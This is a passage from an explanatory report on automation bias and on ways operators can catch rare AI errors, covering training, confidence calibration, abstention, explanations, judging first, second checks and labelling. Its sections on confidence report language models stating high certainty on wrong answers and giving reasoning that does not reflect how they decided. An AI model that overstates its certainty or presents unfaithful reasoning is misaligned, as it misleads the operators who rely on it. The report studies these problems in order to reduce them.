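The study had no control group. Seeing a question twice gives people a second chance to think, even though it doesn't reveal whether the AI gets it right. Testing another 20 people twice without the lesson would have shown how much the second chance helped.

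The scoring raises a further doubt. Five of the questions matched none of the lesson's descriptions, and the correct response was apparently to say "uncertain". Participants got none of these right before the lesson, when they could not have known that the questions fitted none of its descriptions, and 63% afterwards. If those five questions counted towards the total like the rest, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, which could be most of the gain. Stringham and colleagues also marked answers by what followed from the lessons, so a participant could be marked right even if the AI's answer to that question went against the pattern.

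The results for separate subjects are more informative. Scores rose from 13% to 87% on general facts about the world and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, both of which the lessons mentioned. They fell on four subjects that the lessons did not mention:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
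| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |

Participants had been taught that the AI did well on sociology questions, and may have assumed that moral scenarios were similar. Before the lesson, they expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral scenario questions, but afterwards they expected only three failures. The lesson seems to have made them trust the AI more in an area where they had been right to doubt it. An analyst who learns that a chatbot is good at summarising intelligence reports could likewise trust it too much with a manifest attached to one.

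These results suggest that people can learn to apply a lesson to the subjects mentioned in it, but may misjudge whether it applies to others. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its weaknesses cannot be used to predict those of current models. An organisation teaching operators about a current model would have to identify that model's failure patterns, and do so again after each major update.

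### Lessons that make people too cautious

Teaching people about a tool's weaknesses can also lead them to reject good advice. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju hoped that people would judge an AI better after looking for faults in it. They asked 234 people online to decide whether hotel reviews came from real guests. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and the words that had influenced it most, and could then change their answer. They did this for ten reviews and later for ten more. The AI was correct on eight of each ten.

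Between the two sets, about three quarters of participants did eight "debugging" tasks. They judged whether the AI's advice was right, corrected the words it had highlighted, and received feedback. The others did ordinary tasks with the same eight reviews and received no feedback.

After debugging, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They became less willing to accept good advice and got no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own 61% of the time, down from 64%.

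The drop was clearest among people who saw the AI's failures at the start of the debugging tasks. The share of them who switched to correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. He and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression caused the drop. However, the differences between groups, including the one that did no debugging, could be due to chance. Fatigue may also have played a part, since participants took an average of 51 minutes to finish a study planned for 30.

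The choice of examples is another likely cause. The AI was wrong in half of the eight debugging tasks but in only 20% of ordinary ones. Participants did not know its real accuracy, and even before debugging they thought it was right only about 60% of the time. Seeing it fail in half the debugging tasks gave them some reason to trust it less.

A lesson built from a tool's errors carries the same risk. A trainer who shows operators ten handwritten manifests, all misread, may leave them believing that the tool cannot read handwriting at all. In the earlier example, it reads 38 out of 50 handwritten manifests correctly. The trainer could show about three correct readings for every error, or show mostly errors and tell operators the real figures. Operators also need the figure for typed manifests, about one error in 34, so that they don't distrust the tool on all manifests or trust it completely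 on typed ones.

### Practice with planted failures

Operators can also practise with a tool that a trainer has set up to fail. Even if the tool rarely errs in real use, the trainer can include several failures in an afternoon of practice.

Experiencing a failure affects people differently from hearing about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 people who handled several tasks at once in a simulated control room. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while others were only told that it might fail.

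Those who had experienced the misses later relied less on the alarm and made fewer omission errors, because they had learned to watch for faults when it was silent. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors.

An operator can make up for a missed alarm by watching the instruments. Catching a wrong diagnosis takes a different skill, which is looking for evidence against an explanation that already seems to fit. An analyst needs that skill to catch a chatbot's false report of nuclear components, and practising only how to find items that a chatbot left out may not prepare the analyst any better for it.

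Failures seem to make a stronger impression than successes. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected people's trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct advice did. A few planted failures might therefore offset a long run of right answers, at least for a time. But they could also make operators too cautious, as may have happened in the hotel review study. So a trainer who plants one failure in every ten cases should tell operators afterwards how rare failures really are.

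### Failures that nobody rehearsed

Drills are most valuable if they prepare operators for failures that the trainer did not think of. In the manifest example, the handwriting lesson does not cover 28 of the 40 errors. Operators who learn only to look for handwriting will miss those 28, but they may catch some if the drill also makes them a little more careful about every manifest.

Another process-control experiment suggests that drills can fail to carry over even from one known kind of failure to another. Participants trained with an aid that either worked properly, tended to miss faults, or tended to diagnose them wrongly. A week later, they worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust from training also disappeared during the session, so a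 drill's effect on trust in a tool may not last long.

In that experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The result was similar in a simulation where people came to depend on an aid that had been perfect for several trials. Some then lost the aid without warning, and others received a wrong answer from it. The wrong answer reduced accuracy much more than the loss did. An organisation that practises only for losing its AI tools may be preparing staff for the less dangerous failure.

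Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the finding that planted misses reduced omission errors, because training can reduce a problem without preventing it. But that finding comes from only 24 people and concerned the same kind of failure they had met in training. There is much less reason to expect training to protect against a new kind of failure, like the one the Patriot crew faced in Iraq.

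Operators may be able to get around this by rehearsing a check instead of a failure. An analyst could practise opening the original intelligence and finding the sentence that supports each important claim a chatbot makes. This would expose a cargo that the chatbot had invented, whether the cause was bad handwriting, a poor translation or nothing identifiable. The check would miss an error in the original intelligence, such as an outdated record of what stands at a target. None of the experiments above tested this kind of drill.

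Even a well-practised habit can weaken once it becomes optional. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people gather evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. Participants first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they were later free to choose, they did less of both than the training had required.

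They still performed better than they had without the aid, and Patton and colleagues conclude that a short period of enforced good practice can improve later decisions. But some of that improvement may have come from the aid rather than the training. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group that had the same aid but was free to choose from the beginning. The decline in evidence-gathering is more worrying for an organisation that relies on its analysts to check a tool's claims, because it began as soon as the requirement ended.

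## Can the tool warn the operator that it may be wrong?

Operators would depend less on training and habit if the tool marked its doubtful answers. It might do this by showing a confidence level, declining to answer, or giving an explanation or sources that expose a mistake. The warning comes with the answer, so operators don't have to remember a lesson from months before. But it helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and if the operator acts on it.

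### What "90% confident" should mean

A tool is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Testers can't tell from one answer whether a tool is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated tool gets about one in ten of these answers wrong. They need many cases with known answers.

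The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Testers group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers:

| Answers | Average stated confidence | Share that were right | Gap |
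|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.3 percentage points. For an operator about to act on an answer with 95% confidence, the top row matters more than the ECE. The gap there is the smallest, but the tool is wrong 9% of the time, almost twice the 5% implied by its stated confidence.

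A tool can be well calibrated and still give the operator no clue to which answers are wrong. For example, a tool that is right 95% of the time and attaches "95%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

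A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next, and researchers can use these to work out how strongly it favours an answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests, this internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 for two older models on exam questions and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. Users normally see only the text. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, their estimates had an AUC of only about 0.6, so they missed most of the warning available in the probabilities.

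### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

A tool can be well calibrated on ordinary cases and badly overconfident on others. The hypothetical tool that made 10 errors in 980 routine cases and 8 in 20 unusual ones was right 98.2% of the time. If it gave every answer with 98% confidence, a tester would find it almost perfectly calibrated, although it was right in only 60% of the unusual cases. If a war then made half of the cases unusual, the same tool would still give 98% confidence but would be right only about 79% of the time, so the tester's result would no longer apply.

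A better tool would give lower confidence in unusual cases, but this is hard if it only compares a fixed set of answers. A system that can only answer "missile" or "aircraft" has to divide 100% between them even when the object is a balloon. If the balloon resembles a missile in the few features the system uses, "missile" may get 97%. That figure means the object looks much more like a missile than an aircraft, but an operator could easily take it to mean that the object is almost certainly a missile.

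Language models can also state high confidence on questions they are bad at. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models with differently worded prompts and found that their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A gap that large means accuracy was 40% or lower, so the result is little evidence about a tool that is nearly always right on familiar work, but it suggests how such a tool might behave on work it cannot do. The worst failures came when the models' internal probabilities were spread over several answers but they still stated high confidence.

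An AI tool may overstate its certainty more often when it gives a confidence score than when it uses words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) examined a model's responses in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words and in 80% when it gave a score, usually by choosing the top score of 5. Other models may behave differently, but an operator shouldn't assume that a confidence score is more reliable because it looks more exact.

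### How people read a confident answer

A model's expressions of certainty can mislead readers in several languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models on exam questions and had them say how certain they were. GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong 15% of the time across five languages, with 11% in English and a high of 18% in Mandarin. The rates for two smaller Llama models were 39% and 49%, and their confidently worded answers were about as accurate as their hedged ones.

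Models' answers rarely include a statement of confidence unless the user asks for one. According to earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite, people rely on answers without such a statement even more than on answers that claim certainty. An analyst who reads "The manifest lists centrifuge components" may therefore take the missing hedge as a sign of confidence, even though nobody asked the model to state its confidence.

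Length has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Turning a chatbot's one-line answer into a full intelligence report could make it more convincing without adding evidence.

The obvious remedy is to match the model's wording to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting responses in which "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" fitted the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at judging which of the model's answers were right. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

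Hedging is much less useful if the tool does it in every answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate. Such hedging has much the same effect as the general warning that "AI makes mistakes".

People also interpret confidence figures differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". An operator who believed this would skip checking the answer, even though the system had not checked it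 either.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had a small effect on how people viewed a chatbot's answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Someone making a single critical decision has to act before learning this, so the small effect is the relevant one. But the experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, and people might respond differently if they had to act on its answer.

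Operators can also notice a warning but become only slightly less confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain, but people were still quite confident when the AI's certainty was low. Receiving an explanation made no clear difference to their confidence.

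### When the tool declines to answer

A tool can *abstain*, which means that it gives no answer when its confidence is low and leaves the case to a person. Suppose a tool would make 50 errors in 1,000 cases. It declines the 200 cases in which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 40 of the errors:

| | Cases | Errors the tool would make | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
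| Declined | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Answered | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |

Abstention lowers the error rate among the answers that operators see from 5% to 1.25%. But the ten errors that remain are answers the tool gave with high confidence, which operators have the least reason to check. In the earlier ship example, a report was worth checking if it had more than about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. The commander should therefore check every report if the tool never abstains, but act on every report at once if it does, in which case nobody will catch the ten errors.

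With those figures, acting at once is better on average, but this depends on the 1.25%. If a war brings cargoes that the tool misreads with high confidence, the error rate may rise well above 2.4% while the tool declines no more cases than before. The commander would then have no sign that checks had become worthwhile again.

Real tools' confidence may also separate errors from correct answers less well than this tool's does. If we treat its confidence as either high or low, this tool has an AUC of about 0.82, slightly better than the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Some models also answer when they should decline. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* wrongly showed certainty in 27% of the uncertain situations when it had the option to abstain.

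Someone still has to decide the 200 declined cases. If specialists get 5% of them wrong, they make 10 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 20. If they get 25% wrong, they make 50 errors and the total rises to 60, which is worse than letting the tool answer everything. This can easily happen when the cases that are hard for the tool are also hard for people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier research in which people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so their decisions did not improve.

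The operator must also be able to see that the tool has abstained. If a missile-warning system gives no signal both when it detects nothing and when it cannot identify an object, the crew will probably assume that nothing is there. An abstention would then cause the kind of omission error it should prevent. A separate signal for "unidentified object" would prompt the crew to look for themselves.

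### Radiologists and three kinds of explanation

A tool that abstains when unsure can still make confident errors. An explanation could help the operator catch these if it contains a mistake that the operator can recognise. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, without a time limit. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from the language model GPT-4, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

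| Format | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the model's explanation was also wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a gain larger than chance would easily explain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). That gain was also 7.2 points larger than the gain from a single diagnosis.

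The last column shows that radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow right diagnoses more often, in 91% to 94% of cases compared with 81% to 90%. The reasoning seems to have made right diagnoses more persuasive without making wrong ones easier to detect.

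The step-by-step advice was also more accurate, with 16 right diagnoses out of 20 compared with 15 for the single diagnosis. That one extra right answer could account for several of the 7.2 points. When the researchers adjusted for whether the model's output was correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this left out many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

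The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the model's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the reasoning. The wrong diagnoses on the list may simply have been more plausible.

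Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis in 94% of cases when the step-by-step reasoning behind it was wrong, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct. If they had used the reasoning to test the diagnosis, wrong reasoning should have made them more doubtful. They may instead have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

An operator also cannot assume that a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found such explanations did not faithfully reflect the model's actual decision, so it is best to treat the steps as further claims to check.

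### Does the explanation make checking cheaper?

The radiology results fit the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that, for AI advice in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve it to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

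Most explanations of an AI's answer do little to help someone check it. An AI that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most, such as "wowed" and "engaging". The highlights are accurate, but the review may go on to call the film terrible, and the reader would have to read all of it to find out. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, helping someone check the answer matters more than truthfully describing how the AI reached it.

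Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People working with the AI did better than both the AI alone and people alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five of the 29, the explanation did allow verification, and people working with the AI did better than both every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, and someone else might have classified a few differently.

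The radiology experiment gives the argument some support. Step-by-step reasoning can tell a radiologist which features to look for, but deciding whether those features justify the proposed diagnosis still takes most of the work of making one. If the argument is right, such reasoning should improve error detection only a little, and that is what happened. The model alone also did better than every group of radiologists. But the experiment did not measure how long a check took in each format, so it did not test the argument directly.

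*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants. It concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one study, different explanation formats did not significantly help people detect wrong advice about chemotherapy prescriptions. In a study of staff selection, complex explanations added to people's mental workload. Very simple explanations can also mislead, as they did when psychiatrists received wrong advice about antidepressants.

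The review also includes a maze experiment, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking an answer easy enough compared with solving the maze. This supports Fok and Weld's argument, but the experiment is already one of the five successes in their table, so it should not be counted twice.

Another study in the review suggests that an explanation can make one check quicker while drawing attention away from another that would have exposed the AI's error. Researchers gave 92 radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI and should save time by showing radiologists where to look. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they encouraged radiologists to diagnose disease that was not there. The radiologists seem to have concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

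People also have to carry out the check. In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates, those who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants that the system might be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend designing explanations that prompt people to verify the answer themselves. One way to prompt this is to have operators make their own judgement before they see the output.

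Romeo and Conti's review left out conference papers, where researchers publish much of their work on AI explanations, and they acknowledge that their search missed several relevant studies. Still, their results agree well enough with Fok and Weld's to suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify, and that even then it may not help.

### Opening the source

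For a written claim, the most useful explanation is often a quotation with a link to the original document. In the ship example, a specialist needed six hours to check the intelligence. A guilty ship had a 10% chance of escaping in that time, so the expected harm from waiting was 19 units. If the chatbot had linked its claim to a specific line of the manifest, an analyst might have checked it in a few minutes. If this cut the chance of escape to 0.1%, the expected harm from waiting would fall to about 0.2 units, and even a very reliable report would be worth checking.

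The citation itself is weak evidence, because chatbots sometimes misrepresent their sources or cite ones that do not exist, yet it can make an answer look more credible. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people often did not open links to outside sources, and other work showing that they made more use of evidence displayed beside the answer. They also describe an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, although they still followed some wrong answers. An analyst's screen could therefore display the relevant line of the manifest, copied directly from the document so that the chatbot could not alter it, next to the chatbot's claim.

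A quotation is better at exposing false claims than omissions. If a chatbot reports centrifuge parts and the quoted line reads "water pumps", the analyst can see the error at once. If it reports that a ship carries only water pumps and quotes a line that lists water pumps, the quotation is accurate, but centrifuge parts may be listed on another page, so someone still has to read the whole manifest to confirm that the cargo is harmless. Fok and Weld's maze has the same limitation, since a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no way out.

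## How can a decision be arranged so that one wrong output does not settle it?

An analyst with a link to the manifest may still not open it, and may not notice if the tool has left something out. An organisation can reduce this risk by setting in advance who judges first, who checks, and what evidence they consult. Such a procedure can catch an error even when the tool's output shows no sign of uncertainty and nobody has seen the tool fail that way before.

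### Judging before seeing the output

The simplest procedure is for operators to write down their own answer before seeing the tool's, so that a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's assessment from the start. Others recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it. The clearest results are for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree:

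| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the study's broader finding that judging first weakened the AI's influence, whether the AI was right or wrong. Judging first also took no longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

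However, the radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. When they had identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's second opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for those who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. Writing down an answer may make people more committed to it. A procedure could get around this by sending every important disagreement to someone else, whether or not the operator has doubts.

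Doctors revised their answers more readily in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy American physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on where they differed. Those who assessed the cases before seeing the AI's assessment scored 75% on their own and 82% afterwards. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85% overall. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the physicians who started with the AI did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

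The AI alone scored close to 90%, so moving towards its answer usually helped. The trial therefore shows that people who judge first can still accept good advice, but it provides little evidence of how well they resist a rare wrong answer.

### Making people stop and think

Judging first is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

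The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three forcing steps had similar effects, so the researchers combined them:

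| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals on which the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Forcing appears to have lowered the share of right answers by about five percentage points when the AI was right, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also reports that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

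In the earlier ship example, a report had a 5% chance of being wrong, boarding a harmless ship caused 1,000 units of harm, and letting a guilty one escape caused 200. Suppose a forcing step changed the commander's decisions as much as it changed the participants' answers. It would prevent 0.05 × 0.19 × 1,000 = 9.5 units of harm from wrong reports, and cause 0.95 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.5 units by making the commander reject correct reports. These amounts cancel out, so with a more accurate tool the forcing step would do more harm than good.

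Nobody should apply figures from pictures of meals to a real boarding, but the calculation shows that a forcing step needs to prompt a check as well as doubt. If the commander doubts a report and has someone open the manifest, a true report will usually still be accepted after a short delay. A step that only makes the commander more doubtful has much the same drawback as a general warning about AI.

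Other evidence on forcing is less encouraging. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* reports a randomised trial of doctors working without AI. It found no clear benefit, though the researchers could not be sure that participants had engaged with the tool. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

Forcing also helps people more if they enjoy demanding mental work, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and an organisation cannot count on having such people on duty. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, so an organisation may be tempted to drop the step. People who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so staff satisfaction does not reliably show which design catches errors.

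Another approach is for the tool to describe the situation without naming an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. Biased AI recommendations swayed both clinicians and lay people, but descriptive flags did not.

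*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing still centres on the machine's chosen answer, and proposes helping people evaluate the hypotheses they are considering. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, reaches a similar view after studying how pilots decide to divert to another airport. He recommends that AI support the steps leading up to a decision and give a recommendation only near the end. For a suspicious ship, a tool could first collect each source's information about the cargo, and offer an identification only after the analyst has written their own. Zhang's work with pilots was mostly qualitative, so it does not show how many wrong decisions this approach would prevent.

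### How much does a second check add?

Many organisations rely on a second reader. In the standard arm of the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, two people read each woman's mammograms. The second reader can catch a cancer the first missed, but only if the two do not miss the same cancers.

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher. For two checks that each miss a share p of errors, with a correlation of r between their misses, it is:

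p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

An *independent check* does not share the data, method or assumptions of the output it tests. Few checks are completely independent, since even two specialists who have never met may have learned from the same textbook. A commander who hears that two people have each checked a report with 90% reliability may therefore think the report is much less likely to be wrong than it is.

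A second reader who knows the first reader's answer is much less independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. In most double checks, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's result, and these checks brought no clear benefit over a check by one nurse. A second reader should therefore receive the original evidence without the tool's answer or the first reader's. This takes another specialist's time, and someone has to settle disagreements.

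Asking a second AI model is easier but may add little. Butler and Finelli warned that separately written programs for aircraft can fail on the same inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, similarly found that when two language models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two chatbots is some evidence that a claim is true, but much weaker evidence than agreement between a chatbot and someone who has read the manifest.

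A model's answer is also less independent if its input includes the operator's opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases. The models first worked alone, then received a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do their own analysis. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while the best version of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

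On average, the models also repeated 32% of the recommendations that doctors had judged potentially fatal. Running each case 20 times and keeping only advice that appeared in more than half of the answers reduced this to 5%. However, this method cannot expose an error that the model makes nearly every time. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure restored accuracy lost to misleading reasoning.

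An operator can avoid much of this problem by asking a neutral question in a new conversation. "What goods does this manifest list?" is a better check than "Does this manifest list centrifuge parts?", because the second question reveals what the operator suspects.

Two written reports can also amount to one piece of evidence. If two agencies repeat a claim about a cargo from the same chatbot, a commander may think the second report confirms the first. The commander has to ask where each agency got the claim to find out whether the reports are independent.

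### A person whose job is to disagree

An organisation can also assign someone to argue against the tool's output, a role often called devil's advocate. This person looks for the strongest argument that the output is wrong, which brings out objections that others may have missed or been afraid to raise. A junior officer who doubts a report can speak more freely when assigned this role.

Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that someone who really disagreed led to better thinking than someone playing the part. People may discount objections from a critic who would have objected to anything. Neither work studied rare errors by AI tools.

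The critic also needs access to the original evidence. Someone who has only the report on a ship can ask whether the cargo might have an innocent use, but cannot discover that the manifest never mentions the cargo. Most reports from a good tool are true, so the critic will usually be arguing against a true one. It therefore makes sense for an objection to trigger a check, and for its result to decide whether the report stands.

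### Labels and the original data

As far as is known, the report on the Chinese ship had no label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A useful label might read, "A chatbot identified the cargo. Nobody has compared this with the manifest." Writing it would take seconds, and every later reader would know what still needed checking.

Labelling a report only as "AI-generated" is less helpful. Altay and Gilardi's (2024) *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* found that this label reduced belief in both true and false headlines. Labelling only part of a report can also make the rest seem more reliable. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) similarly found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe false headlines without one, which they called the "implied truth effect". Intelligence officers may respond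 differently to reports than the participants did to news headlines. But if AI has helped with almost every report, labels can distinguish between reports only if they specify what the AI did and what a person has verified.

Returning to the original data is usually a more independent check than rereading the report, because a specialist who opens the manifest does not depend on the chatbot's reading of it. The check may take minutes if the document is at hand, or hours if the specialist first has to obtain it.

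If the original data may be out of date, as they probably were for the Minab strike, analysts also need different data, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who has seen the site.

### Three nuclear false alarms

Officers who watch for nuclear attacks have had to make such checks within minutes. The best official sources on the American cases are *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, and the General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine evaluations of warning data between January 1979 and June 1980, almost seven a day. In 147 cases, officers had to assess a possible threat. The officers therefore knew that a signal from the system usually had a harmless cause.

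On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. The data came from a test scenario, often described as a training tape, that had entered the live warning system. Officers took about six minutes to contact the satellite and radar sites directly and establish that none had detected an attack. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

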